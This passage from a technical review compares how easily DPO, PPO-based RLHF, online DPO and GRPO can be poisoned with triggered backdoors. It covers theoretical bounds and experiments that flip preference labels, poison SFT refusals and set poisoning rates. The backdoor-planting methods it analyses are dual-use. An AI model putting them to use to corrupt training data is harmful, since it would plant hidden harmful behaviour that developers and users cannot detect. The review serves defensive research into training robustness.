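The gap can be small when only a few answers are plausible. As a baseline for their image attack, Jian and Yang flipped the labels on simple colour questions used to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. With 2% of the data poisoned, the model gave the wrong colour for a traffic light in 98.5% of new images. With 5% poisoned, it gave the wrong colour for a car in 64%. If a model almost always answers "red" or "green", making one answer less likely mostly makes the other more likely.

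## The case that neither method is safer in general

Experiments can't easily show whether one method is inherently easier to poison, because studies differ in their models, poison and amount of training. A mathematical model can hold these fixed. Nika and colleagues used one to study how many comparisons an attacker must add to the data to make each method produce a chosen policy. The further that policy is from the reference policy, the harder DPO becomes to poison relative to reward-model RLHF. This is the opposite of the usual claim from experiments, that DPO is easier to poison.

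The theorem behind this reading applies only weakly to datasets of realistic size. A later analysis gives a better reason to doubt that either method is always safer, because it finds that false labels appear in the error bounds for both methods in the same way.

### Forcing a policy by adding pairs

The attacker knows the dataset, the reference policy and the training method, and adds new comparisons to n̄ clean ones. The attack succeeds if the trained policy ends up within a set distance of the target policy, where distance is the total difference in response probabilities, averaged over prompts. Scores are linear in fixed features ψ, and policies are log-linear in the same features.

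Both losses include a penalty on the weights. The reward model's penalty is (λ/2)‖φ‖², where φ holds the weights that turn features into a score. DPO's penalty is (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², which pulls the policy's weights θ back towards the reference policy's weights θ_ref.

Suppose first that there are no clean comparisons. The attacker wants the reward model to settle at weights φ†, whose ideal policy is the target. At φ†, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ‖φ†‖, and the added pairs have to balance it. A pair that points along φ† with margin m contributes m/(1 + e^m) towards the λ‖φ†‖² required. This contribution is small when m is small, because the two responses hardly differ, and when m is large, because the model already fits the pair. It peaks at about 0.278, when m ≈ 1.28. Nika and colleagues call this maximum ξ_max. The attacker therefore needs about λ‖φ†‖²/ξ_max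 copies of a single well-chosen pair.

Clean comparisons may resist the attack. No feature vector is longer than 1, so no clean comparison can pull with a strength greater than 2. If all of them pulled directly against the attacker, the number of added pairs would still satisfy

n_RLHF ≤ (λ‖φ†‖² + 2n̄‖φ†‖)/ξ_max

rounded up. This is an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, since the clean data will usually resist less.

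For DPO, Nika and colleagues derive a lower bound. Let D = ‖θ† − θ_ref‖ be the distance in weights between the target and the reference policy, and let s be the error in the weights that the attacker can tolerate. Without clean data, the same balancing argument requires at least (λ/ξ_max)(D − s)² pairs. With clean data, the best case for the attacker is that every clean comparison already belongs to the ideal poisoned set, which saves n̄ pairs:

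n_DPO ≥ (λ/ξ_max)(D − s)² − n̄

Dividing the lower bound by the upper one gives their comparison theorem:

n_DPO ≥ κ₁ · n_RLHF

where κ₁ = [(λ/ξ_max)(D − s)² − n̄] / ⌈(λ‖φ†‖² + 2n̄‖φ†‖)/ξ_max⌉

and the brackets in the denominator mean rounding up. The numerator grows with D, which is the basis for the claim that DPO has a stronger tendency to stay near the reference policy under attack.

Nika and colleagues also analyse reward-model RLHF without a KL penalty. The policy then picks the highest-scoring response, so the attacker has to make the target policy's response score highest by a set margin for every prompt, and the reference policy has no effect. Their upper bound in this case grows with the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which is far too large in language for the bound to be useful.

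### How much the theorem establishes

Subtracting n̄ often makes the DPO lower bound negative, and therefore uninformative. The paper gives no numerical examples, so the figures here are calculated separately from its formulas. With λ = 1, negligible tolerance and a distance of 10, the bound is about 360 − n̄, which is negative for any dataset with more than about 360 clean comparisons. For the 42,537 comparisons in harmless-base, the bound is positive only if the distance exceeds about 109.

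Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when the target is too close or the clean dataset too large. They argue that assuming a distant target is not restrictive, because in practice an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference policy. Their argument is plausible for a distance of 109, which could shift the log-odds between two responses by up to 218, since the responses' features differ by at most 2. Training might conceivably produce a shift that large for replies of several hundred tokens.

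But a positive bound isn't enough to show that DPO is harder to poison, because the theorem shows this only when κ₁ is greater than 1. To see when that happens, let the two pipelines use the same features, so that φ† = β(θ† − θ_ref), and set β = 0.1.

| Distance D | Pairs needed against DPO, at least | Pairs needed against the reward-model route, at most | κ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No bound | 306,000 | Negative |
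| 200 | 101,000 | 6.1 million | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 million | 31 million | 0.12 |
| 8,600 | 266 million | 265 million | 1.0 |

At a distance of 200, the theorem guarantees only that poisoning DPO takes at least 1.7% as many pairs as poisoning the reward-model route, so DPO could still be nearly 60 times easier to poison. The distance must be about 8,600 to reach κ₁ = 1, which allows log-odds to shift by up to 17,200. A shift that large, spread evenly over two fifty-token replies, would change the relative probability of each pair of tokens by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁹.

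The table also shows how loose the upper bound is. At a distance of 10, it is seven times the number of clean pairs, whereas Rando and Tramèr planted a working backdoor with about 2,100 poisoned pairs. Their attack had a different goal, but the bound doesn't predict how many poisoned pairs a real attack would need.

Nika and colleagues also use the same weight penalty λ for both methods, although the two pipelines are equivalent only if DPO's penalty is β² times the reward model's. At β = 0.1, their DPO penalty is therefore a hundred times too strong for a fair comparison.

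This difference alone can produce the apparent advantage. With no clean data, λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the formulas give 360 pairs to poison DPO and 4 to poison the reward-model route. If DPO's penalty is β²λ instead, both numbers are 4. With clean data and matched penalties, the two bounds have the same first term, but one then subtracts n̄ and the other adds a positive amount. κ₁ therefore never exceeds 1, and the theorem can't show at any distance that DPO is harder to poison.

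The usual DPO loss has no penalty on the weights. Early stopping can have a similar effect, however, because training starts at the reference policy and DPO's margins move slowly at low β. A short DPO run might therefore stay closer to the reference policy than the ideal solution would, as Nika and colleagues suggest. But their model does not account for early stopping in PPO, which developers can also use.

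The comparison theorem is also one-sided. It gives a lower bound on the amount of poisoning needed to attack DPO and an upper bound on the amount needed to attack the reward-model route, so it can only be used to show that DPO is harder to poison. Proving the reverse would require a lower bound for the reward-model route, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### False labels or thin coverage

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study an attacker who inspects the comparisons and then changes any labels they choose, up to a fraction α of the total. They bound how much worse the trained policy can be than a good one under the true reward, rather than counting the pairs needed to reach a target.

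Both pipelines can be treated as the same statistical problem. Each comparison is a data point with Δψ as the input and the label as the outcome, and logistic regression estimates the weights that link the two. The true weights are those of the true reward for the reward model, and β(θ* − θ_ref) for DPO, where θ* is the ideal policy's parameter vector. The attacker corrupts the same labels in both cases, so one bound on the estimation error covers both.

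With no privacy protection, the part of the bound that comes from corruption is

reward-model route: C · √(d · κ_one) · √α/γ

DPO: C · B · √κ_all · √α/γ

Here C is a constant, d is the number of features, B is the maximum length of the policy's weight vector, and γ shrinks as the possible margins grow. If B is on the order of √d, which Zhou and colleagues consider typical, the two expressions differ only in κ.

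The κ terms measure coverage, or how well the dataset's responses represent those the trained policy might write. κ is the largest ratio, across all directions in feature space, of the variation among a policy's responses to the variation among those in the data. For the reward-model route, κ_one involves only a reference policy and the good policy used as the benchmark. For DPO, κ_all is the largest value for any policy in the class, which is often much higher.

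In the presentation example, suppose the dataset has thousands of pairs that contrast warm and blunt replies, but only three that involve telling the speaker to cancel. A few false labels on those three pairs could make cancelling look like excellent advice. DPO cannot mark that conclusion as uncertain, so its bound has to allow for a policy that acts on it. The reward-model method that Zhou and colleagues analyse is pessimistic. It considers every reward function reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the least favourable one, so three labels do little to improve its assessment of a policy that advises cancelling.

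The bounds therefore differ because of coverage, not the false labels. Zhou and colleagues call coverage the "key (and only)" difference between the two methods. Both bounds contain √α, where α is the poisoning rate, so a tenfold increase in poisoning raises either bound by a factor of about 3.2. If the data vary enough in every direction, the estimation error becomes proportional to α itself. Zhou and colleagues prove the resulting policy bound for reward-model RLHF, but the estimation error it depends on is the same for DPO.

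Collecting more comparisons shrinks the random part of this estimation error, but the part caused by the attacker stays the same if the poisoning rate does. The attacker chooses which labels to falsify after seeing the data, so the false labels don't necessarily average out as random mistakes can.

Zhou and colleagues also consider the case where developers randomly flip some labels to protect annotators' privacy. The corruption term doesn't grow if the attacker acts before the flips, but it grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) if the attacker acts after them. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and the factor is about 2.2 at ε = 1. The result is again the same for both pipelines.

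The coverage result doesn't prove that ordinary RLHF is safer. The better coverage term depends on searching for the least favourable reward that fits the labels, which ordinary PPO doesn't do. Both results are also upper bounds, and a method with a higher upper bound may still do better in practice. However, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ordinary DPO can't avoid depending on coverage of every policy, which gives more weight to the result for DPO.

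The earlier comparison by Nika and other colleagues, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, involves no poison but also finds no fixed ranking. For linear rewards, the error that comes from having n comparisons is of the order of

√(d_R/n) for the reward-model route and d_P/(βn) for DPO

where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. Leaving constants aside, suppose both have 4,096 features and β is 0.1. With 42,537 comparisons, the reward-model route's error term is 0.31 and DPO's is 0.96. DPO's term falls faster as n grows, and it becomes the smaller of the two above about 410,000 comparisons.

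The ranking of the two methods can also change when no linear reward fits the labels. Reward-model RLHF then has a constant extra error, while a developer can reduce DPO's extra error by adjusting β. Like the proofs by Shi and colleagues, these results also apply to poisoned labels that follow a consistent rule.

### Feature counts and the cost of flipping

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* leaves label flips to future work. Kusaka and colleagues give bounds for them, again assuming fixed features. They treat the ideal policies of RLHF and DPO as the same, so their results apply to both methods and do not show which is safer.

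Sets of flips with the same summed shift in features have the same effect, so an attacker can look for the smallest set with a given sum. Suppose three comparisons have feature differences of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Flipping the third shifts the total by the same amount as flipping the first two, so the attacker needs one flip where a naive attack uses two. If a third feature is present only in the third comparison, that comparison's difference becomes (1, 1, 1). Flipping it no longer produces the same shift as flipping the first two, so the attacker has to make both flips.

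The general version is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve. Let a be the list of label changes in some existing attack, with one entry for each comparison. Only part of a affects the trained reward. This part is Pa, the projection of a onto the patterns of change that the features can register. If the attacker pays for the total amount of label change, the minimum cost is at least

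‖Pa‖² / max|Pa|

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of Pa and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute size. In the example with two features, a is (−1, −1, 0) and Pa is (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3). The bound is (2/3)/(2/3) = 1, which is exactly the one flip required.

P can register no more independent patterns than there are features. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 features in its last layer, so at most 4,096 of the 42,537 possible patterns on harmless-base would matter, just under 10%. Much of a carelessly chosen attack could therefore have no effect, and an attacker could remove that part. In simulations with random features, Kusaka and colleagues found that this made attacks smaller once the comparisons outnumbered the features by about five to one. When they tried it on language models, it did not make the attack smaller on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which was too small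 relative to the models' feature counts.

This is why a small reward model could be an easier target than a large policy. But extra features may no longer protect a model when training can change them. In the worst case, the model could learn features that register only one pattern, the attacker's target reward, and the attacker would have to match a single total instead of thousands. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too conservative as a forecast, because real training may never find such features, or may learn another reward that fits the labels equally well.

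There is also a guarantee in the other direction, but only for DPO. Yang and colleagues propose discarding the K comparisons with the largest feature differences before training, because flipping their labels would shift the gradient most. They prove that if an attacker flips at most K labels, the trained weights stay within a fixed distance of those DPO would produce from the full dataset with no flipped labels, however long training lasts. They assume the weights stay in a bounded region around the reference policy.

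The guaranteed distance can be very large. If there are 4,096 features, K is 5% of the data, β is 0.1 and every feature difference has the maximum length of 2, the formula from Yang and colleagues gives at least 12,500, even larger than the distance at which κ₁ reaches 1. They recognize that the guarantee is weak when the data barely vary in some direction, and they add a penalty on the weights to tighten it. The penalty also moves the policy away from what clean DPO would have learned.

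### What the models leave out

None of these analyses includes PPO's sampling. They assume that the second stage of the reward-model route finds the best policy for the learned scores. They therefore omit that route's most likely source of protection, which is that the policy may never generate what a poisoned reward model would reward. They also omit the repeated selection that strengthened the attacker's pattern in *Best-of-Venom*.

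Most of the results also assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, so they can't explain why a rare trigger takes longer to learn than a common one. The 2024 comparison is a partial exception because it gives bounds for unfinished training on clean data. In those bounds, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1/n for the reward model and 1 − β/n for DPO. At β = 0.1, DPO needs about ten times as many steps for the same relative reduction.

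A linear model could represent triggers as extra features, but rare triggers barely affect these studies' measures of success, because both the distance to the target policy and the loss of reward are averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the policy behaves as badly as possible on those prompts and perfectly on the rest. Its average reward falls by at most 0.1% of the possible range, so even a very tight bound on average reward would permit the backdoor. In the model by Nika and colleagues, the total difference in response probabilities between two policies is at most 2 for any one prompt. With the same trigger frequency, a policy unaffected by the trigger could differ from the attacker's target by no more than 0.002 on average. Unless the tolerance were set below that, the failed attack would count as a success.

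Finally, language models learn their features as they train. A model might develop a new feature for the attacker's pattern, or it might merge that pattern with an ordinary one and spread the effect to unrelated prompts. Either would change how many flips an attacker needs and what behaviour they produce. Nika and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether an attacker can force a chosen policy on either method without the assumption of linear features. Experiments have shown that attackers can change what such models do, but that is a less strict goal than making the whole policy match a target.

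## Does the model already produce the behaviour the poison rewards?

PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy sometimes generates, whereas DPO trains on the attacker's preferred response even if the policy would never generate it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as an advantage of DPO because the responses can come from another model.

How much this matters depends on how often the policy shows the behaviour before preference training starts. For illustration, suppose that on triggered prompts the policy gives a harmful answer with probability q and otherwise refuses. PPO trains against a poisoned reward model that scores the harmful answer one point higher, and DPO trains on flipped comparisons at β = 0.1. With plain gradient descent, equal learning rates and no KL penalty in PPO, the time before the policy gives the harmful answer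 half the time is

PPO: 2L + (1 − q)/q − q/(1 − q)

DPO: L/β + (e^(βL) − 1)/β²

Here L = log((1 − q)/q) is the starting log-odds of refusing, and time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Harmful answers at the start | Time for PPO | Time for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 243 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 169 |
| 1% | 108 | 104 |
| 5% | 25 | 64 |
| 20% | 7 | 29 |

When q is small, PPO's time is roughly 1/q, while DPO's changes far less. The reward model is equally corrupt in every row, yet PPO takes 40 times as long as DPO in the first row and a quarter as long in the last. The two methods take equally long when q is about 1%, a value that depends on the chosen settings, though the overall pattern does not. Training through a reward model can therefore appear to weaken or strengthen the poison's effect, depending on the starting policy.

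### Poisoning one stage or both

Sanderson and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by poisoning the SFT data and the comparisons separately. They used Llama 3 8B (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Their SFT data contained 4,500 refusals of harmful requests among 20,000 ordinary instructions. To poison it, they added a trigger, an ordinary English sentence, to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. For preference training, they used harmless-base in both pipelines. They put the same trigger into randomly chosen comparisons, flipped the labels, and reused those prompts for PPO. Each stage lasted one epoch.

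Each model answered 250 held-out harmful questions. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it agreed to the request, even if it only offered to help. Nonsense counted as a failure. Because this measure ignores how much harmful detail an answer contains, clean reward scores were also compared.

Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, cut the SFT backdoor's success rate from above 90% to near zero in every model, so a developer who tested the finished model would not have found the backdoor.

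The table gives the DPO results for Qwen3 1.7B. The last column is calculated from the sizes of the two datasets, taking harmless-base as 42,537 comparisons.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Attack success | Poisoned examples in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% | Up to 180 |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% | 638 |
| None | 2% | 100% | 851 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 448 |
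| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | 303 |

With DPO, random flips in 2% of the comparisons were enough for complete success without any poisoned SFT examples. Adding about 23 such examples halved the number of flips needed, and the attack reached a high success rate in fewer training steps than when all the poison was in the comparisons.

One per cent of the refusals is 45 examples and one per cent of the comparisons is 425, so the sum of the two percentages is a poor measure of how many examples an attack poisons. Sanderson and colleagues treat that sum as a single budget and conclude that splitting 1.5% across the stages beats using it all on DPO. This conclusion holds up, because the split also used fewer poisoned examples. But they also contrast the split with a "greater total budget" of 2.5% that reached only 60.8%, and that attack used the fewest poisoned examples of the three.

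The paper loosely describes SFT poison and comparison poison as "additive" under DPO. SFT poison makes it easier to attack the comparisons, but has no effect by itself after DPO on clean comparisons.

With PPO, poisoning only the comparisons or only the SFT data did not work. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons produced no meaningful success when the SFT data was clean, but the larger models complied with triggered requests when 2% of the refusals in the SFT data were also poisoned. On Llama 3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough to produce a clear gap in clean reward scores, and poisoning more of them made the answers worse.

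The caption to the grid of PPO success rates names Qwen3 1.7B, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant to the PPO attack, so it isn't clear which model the grid shows. The Llama 3 8B results independently support the same conclusion. Across all the combinations tested, triggered and ordinary answers differed in clean reward score only when both datasets contained poison.

The study also used β = 0.1 and updated all the model's weights for DPO, but used β = 0.3 and LoRA for PPO. In the ideal solution, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% reaches 50% when its reward margin is β · log 999, which is 0.69 for DPO and 2.07 for PPO. The poison therefore had to produce a margin three times as large under PPO to reach the same policy, even ignoring the effects of sampling. This difference in β probably explains some of the gap between the methods.

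### Keeping a behaviour and creating one

The ideal-policy equation suggests why the two poisons complement each other under PPO. Suppose SFT has left a policy that complies with 90% of triggered requests. If a clean reward model scores refusal two points higher than compliance, the ideal policy at β = 0.3 complies with only 1% of them. If a poisoned reward model scores the two answers equally, compliance stays at 90%, so the attacker only needs to remove the reward model's preference for refusal.

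When the SFT data is clean, it is much harder for a poisoned reward model to make the policy produce the behaviour. If the reward model scores the behaviour the same as the alternatives, a policy that starts out producing it 0.1% of the time will still produce it 0.1% of the time. Even if the reward model scores the behaviour much higher, the score has an effect only after the policy happens to sample it.

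On this reading, the successful runs by Sanderson and colleagues are weak evidence for amplification. At a 2% SFT poisoning rate the behaviour was already near its maximum, so the poisoned reward model mostly preserved it. *Best-of-Venom* is stronger evidence, because several of its attacks raised the behaviour's rate from a few per cent to a far higher level.

It also casts doubt on the claim by Sanderson and colleagues that preference training merely deactivates the SFT backdoor. They base this on the attack succeeding when the comparisons are poisoned too, but in those runs the poisoned comparisons were present from the start of preference training, so the backdoor may never have gone away. A deactivated backdoor would be one that clean training had suppressed and later poison brought back.

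Their three-stage pipeline comes close to testing that. They poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO against a reward model trained with 5% poison. The backdoor did not return in either Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. Clean DPO had apparently made the behaviour too rare for PPO to find, even if traces of it remained in the weights. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead, the backdoor survived into PPO. Poisoning all three stages also gave a strong attack.

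Clean training removes a planted behaviour only if it discourages that behaviour. Preference training on harmless-base teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general, and this seems to carry over to requests that contain the trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted a backdoor in a tool-using agent by poisoning 5% of the SFT data, then trained the agent with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding only task completion. The agent could misbehave and still complete its task, so this reward did not discourage the planted behaviour. Over three epochs, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

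The behaviour also has to occur on the right prompts. Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who used different triggers and didn't know of each other, one poisoning the SFT data and the other the comparisons. They poisoned 1% of the refusals for Llama 3 8B, and either 1% of the DPO comparisons or 3% of the reward model's comparisons.

After DPO, the average clean reward score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. With both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO attacker's trigger alone. After PPO, the SFT attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost none. This fits the sampling account, because the policy had learned to comply when the prompt contained one trigger, while the reward model rewarded compliance when it contained the other. The 3% poisoning rate may also have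 been too low, since the successful PPO attacks used 5%.

Two attackers working independently are therefore unlikely to complete each other's attack on reward-model RLHF. One attacker can do it alone if the developer reuses the preferred responses from a comparison dataset for SFT, which is common practice. Each poisoned comparison then trains the language model to produce the behaviour and the reward model to reward it.

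Poisoning can fail even when the model already produces the behaviour, as it did with Qwen3 1.7B. The model's triggered and ordinary answers remained almost indistinguishable after PPO, even with 2% of the refusals and 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a capacity threshold. They don't report how well the poisoned reward models ranked triggered pairs, so the small reward model may have failed to learn the exception, or the small policy may have lost the behaviour despite the reward.

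### Rereading the earlier experiments

In the studies by Baumgärtner and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr, the starting policies had already been trained to imitate poisoned responses, so neither study measures how a poisoned reward model affects a policy that was never trained on the attacker's text.

Rando and Tramèr found that SFT on poisoned data alone produced no universal jailbreak, but SFT may have contributed more than this result suggests. They tested the RLHF policies with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If they tested the SFT models the same way, they could have missed a harmful answer that the model would write one time in ten under random sampling. PPO samples at random during training, so it would often have produced such answers.

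Their footnote that the attack also works after clean SFT appears to contradict the 2026 result. The footnote gives no figures, so any way of reconciling the two is conjecture.

The most likely explanation is that the starting policies differed. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, and after clean SFT the models almost never complied. Many of the preferred responses in harmless-base instead deflect, ask a question or give a bland answer, so a policy that imitates them probably complies more often. If it initially complied 1% or 2% of the time, one pass over 2,100 triggered prompts would yield about 20 to 40 harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

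A difference in poisoning rate could also explain the discrepancy. The footnote doesn't give a rate, and Rando and Tramèr tested up to 10%. The 2026 study reports no results above 5% for the reward model alone. If clean SFT raises the threshold from 5% to, say, 8%, both statements are true.

The strength of the KL penalty is another possible explanation, since Rando and Tramèr may have settled on one weaker than 0.3. Their PPO loss also contains a supervised term that keeps training the policy on stored text. This could plant the behaviour if the text included poison, but that seems unlikely because they describe the text as pretraining data.

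Rando and Tramèr judged success by clean reward scores, while the 2026 study by Sanderson and colleagues mostly used compliance. This difference explains less than one might expect, because the 2026 study also found no gap in reward scores on Llama 3 8B without SFT poison.

If poisoned SFT removes most of PPO's disadvantage, PPO and DPO should perform similarly when both start from a poisoned SFT model. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares them under this condition. Its attacks aimed to make models comply with violent requests from angry users. They followed Rando and Tramèr's training recipe, with poisoned data in both SFT and preference training. Some attacks used a single rare string as the trigger, and others used many different angry phrases. The table shows the share of triggered requests that Gemma 2B, a 2024 model, answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.1.

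| Trigger | Poisoning rate | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Rare string | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Angry phrases | 1% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Angry phrases | 10% | 75.5% | 68.5% |

Dutta and colleagues read the slightly lower PPO figures as confirmation that DPO is easier to poison. But the gap is at most 8 points, and in one row PPO's figure is higher. A gap that small doesn't fit the view that PPO needs about ten times as much poison as DPO. The attack's success against PPO with 1% poison is also hard to reconcile with the failure at 4% in the universal jailbreak experiments. It probably helped that the attack was narrower, covering only violent requests, and that the same Gemma models already answered harmfully on 21% to 27% of ordinary inputs.

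The length-poisoning experiments by Wang and colleagues succeeded after clean SFT, which fits the same account. Any policy writes some long answers and some short ones, so PPO had plenty of the wanted behaviour to reinforce.

DPO only partly avoids this dependence. It trains on responses already in the dataset, so the model doesn't need to sample the response the poison favours during training, but the trained model must still give that response enough probability to generate it. The models that Wu and colleagues trained learned to prefer the attacker's stance but seldom wrote it.

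### Online DPO

Many newer pipelines combine features of reward-model RLHF and DPO. In online DPO, the developer builds comparisons from responses the policy writes during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is treated as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The developer then updates the policy with a DPO step on that pair, and the loop repeats.

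Online DPO uses DPO's loss, but poison reaches the policy as it does in reward-model RLHF. The attacker's responses train only the reward model, which then scores responses sampled from the policy. A corrupted score matters only if one of those samples shows the rewarded behaviour. Each time the score favours such a sample, training makes the behaviour more common in the next batch. Online DPO should therefore resist poison that rewards something the policy never writes, and amplify poison that rewards something it writes occasionally.

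A theoretical result for clean data suggests the same thing. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of DPO that draws each new batch from the current policy. It proves that learners limited to responses from the starting policy can need exponentially more data. Drawing from the current policy helps because, as the policy improves, it produces better responses to learn from. If the scores are corrupt, the same process would produce more and more of the responses the attacker wants.

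The result also depends on who labels the fresh pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate preference model classified generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. That helps the developer if the preference model was trained on clean comparisons. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a language model annotates the pairs, so an attacker would have to corrupt that model or an earlier stage. Where people label the fresh pairs, a malicious annotator can only choose between answers the policy has just written, much like the users in *LLM Hypnosis*.

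None of these works poisons the data, so the behaviour of online DPO under attack remains a prediction.

### GRPO with a learned reward and with a rule

Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO because the version they describe scores answers by rule. But GRPO is a way of updating a policy from scores, and the scores can come from anywhere. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is

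A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the rewards come from a model trained on human comparisons, GRPO is another way to carry out the second stage of reward-model RLHF, and poisoned comparisons can affect it as they affect PPO.

GRPO might even be more exposed. If one response in a group of eight complies with a triggered request and the other seven refuse with identical scores, the compliant response has an advantage of 2.65. This is true whether the poisoned reward model scores it 0.3 points higher or 3, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A partly corrupted reward model could then reinforce compliance nearly as strongly as a fully corrupted one, at least until the KL penalty grows large enough to counter it. In practice, refusals differ in score, so ordinary variation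 could mask a small gap caused by the poison.

Sampling eight responses per prompt also gives rare behaviour more chances to appear. At a starting rate of 0.1%, one pass over 2,100 triggered prompts would produce about 17 harmful answers, compared with about two for PPO with one sample per prompt. But fewer than 1% of the groups of eight would contain a harmful answer.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) shows that GRPO can stall badly in that situation. The researchers trained backdoored models to reveal their own triggers, using a language-model judge's scores of their guesses as the reward. At first the models almost never guessed well, and the few good guesses gave too weak a signal to make good guesses more likely. Training worked after the researchers replaced 10% of the sampled responses with high-scoring ones saved from earlier steps. Training with a poisoned reward model runs into the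 same obstacle, and the attacker can't insert saved responses.

In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), the attacker can supply responses directly, because the paper studies decentralised GRPO, where untrusted computers generate some of them. A malicious participant can send a correct answer with unwanted text inside it, and the answer's high advantage reinforces all of its tokens, including the unwanted ones. Sanderson and colleagues mention this attack but exclude it because they assume a trusted compute provider. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the attacker has still more power, including the choice of reward, and uses GRPO to plant a jailbreak. This confirms that GRPO can teach a triggered behaviour, but it doesn't show how many poisoned comparisons an attacker would need, because the attack uses none.

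When a fixed rule assigns the reward, there are no comparisons to poison, but an attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and coding tasks, an average of about 2%, without changing the rule that checked the answers. Each poisoned prompt tied a harmful request to a checkable task, so a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the task. After training on the poisoned mathematics set, Llama 3 8B answered 75.7% of triggered harmful requests, compared with 10.7% after clean training. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 67.1% and 15.6%.

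### Can a strong model do without poisoned fine-tuning?

The best objection is that capable models have seen nearly every kind of text, so they may already produce the behaviour the poison rewards often enough for PPO to reinforce it after clean SFT. The protection seen in the 2026 study would then be an artefact of starting from a heavily fine-tuned model.

The objection is right for ordinary behaviours. Models' responses already vary in length, tone and flattery, and they sometimes mention well-known companies unprompted, so an attacker who wants more of these behaviours doesn't need to poison the SFT data. Baumgärtner and colleagues' rule of thumb, that poisoning only the reward model requires a mention rate above 5.3%, would rule out obscure names much more often than famous ones.

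The evidence on harmful compliance is mixed. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful answers rare but does not remove them, and they found that repeated sampling brings them out. Before any poisoned training, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to their triggered prompts 9% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so nearly 25% of the time. The arithmetic at the start of this section implies that PPO would amplify behaviour this common faster than DPO would.

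However, those prompts were long instructions that worked as weak jailbreaks on their own. A short string of the kind used in most poisoning studies doesn't raise the starting rate. Rando and Tramèr confirmed that their trigger had no effect on a policy trained on clean data. The attack by Guo and colleagues, the most successful of the reinforcement-learning ones, also depended on choosing prompts that similar models already answered harmfully some of the time. When they skipped that check, attack success on one benchmark dropped from 59% to 9%, compared with 2% for the original model.

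The same team compared the training methods directly, using 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples for each. SFT was the easiest to poison, with about 50 examples having the same effect as 200 in rule-based GRPO. RLHF with a learned reward model was the hardest, and the corrupted reward signal hardly changed the policy. The universal jailbreak used far more poisoned examples, about 2,100, so these results don't rule out a larger attack succeeding.

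A 5% poisoning rate also failed on the 8-billion-parameter models of 2024 and 2025 when their SFT data was clean, so size alone was not enough to make the models produce the behaviour. Those runs lasted one epoch with a fairly strong KL penalty. Because the time PPO needs to start learning the behaviour grows as 1/q, the attack might have succeeded in a longer run with a weaker penalty.

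## Why reported poisoning rates differ

A published poisoning rate depends on the training method, the size of the dataset, what the attacker knows and wants, and how the researchers measured success. Studies can correctly report rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5% without establishing which method is easier to poison.

The reported rates also differ in what they represent. Rando and Tramèr, and Pathmanathan and colleagues, tried a series of rates and reported the lowest that worked. Fu and colleagues chose 3% for one type of attack and 5% for another so that the poison would take effect. Sanderson and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5% in their PPO experiments, and poisoned comparisons failed on their own at that rate.

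### The figures side by side

The table converts the main rates into numbers of poisoned examples. The counts for Sanderson and colleagues assume they used all 42,537 comparisons in harmless-base. Fu and colleagues mostly compared models at a fixed rate, so their results appear later.

| Study | Pipeline and model | Dataset size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | How chosen | Trigger | Poison in SFT data | Measure of success |
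|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO, Llama 2 7B and 13B | 42,537 | 5% | 2,127 | Random | Yes | Yes | Gap in clean reward score |
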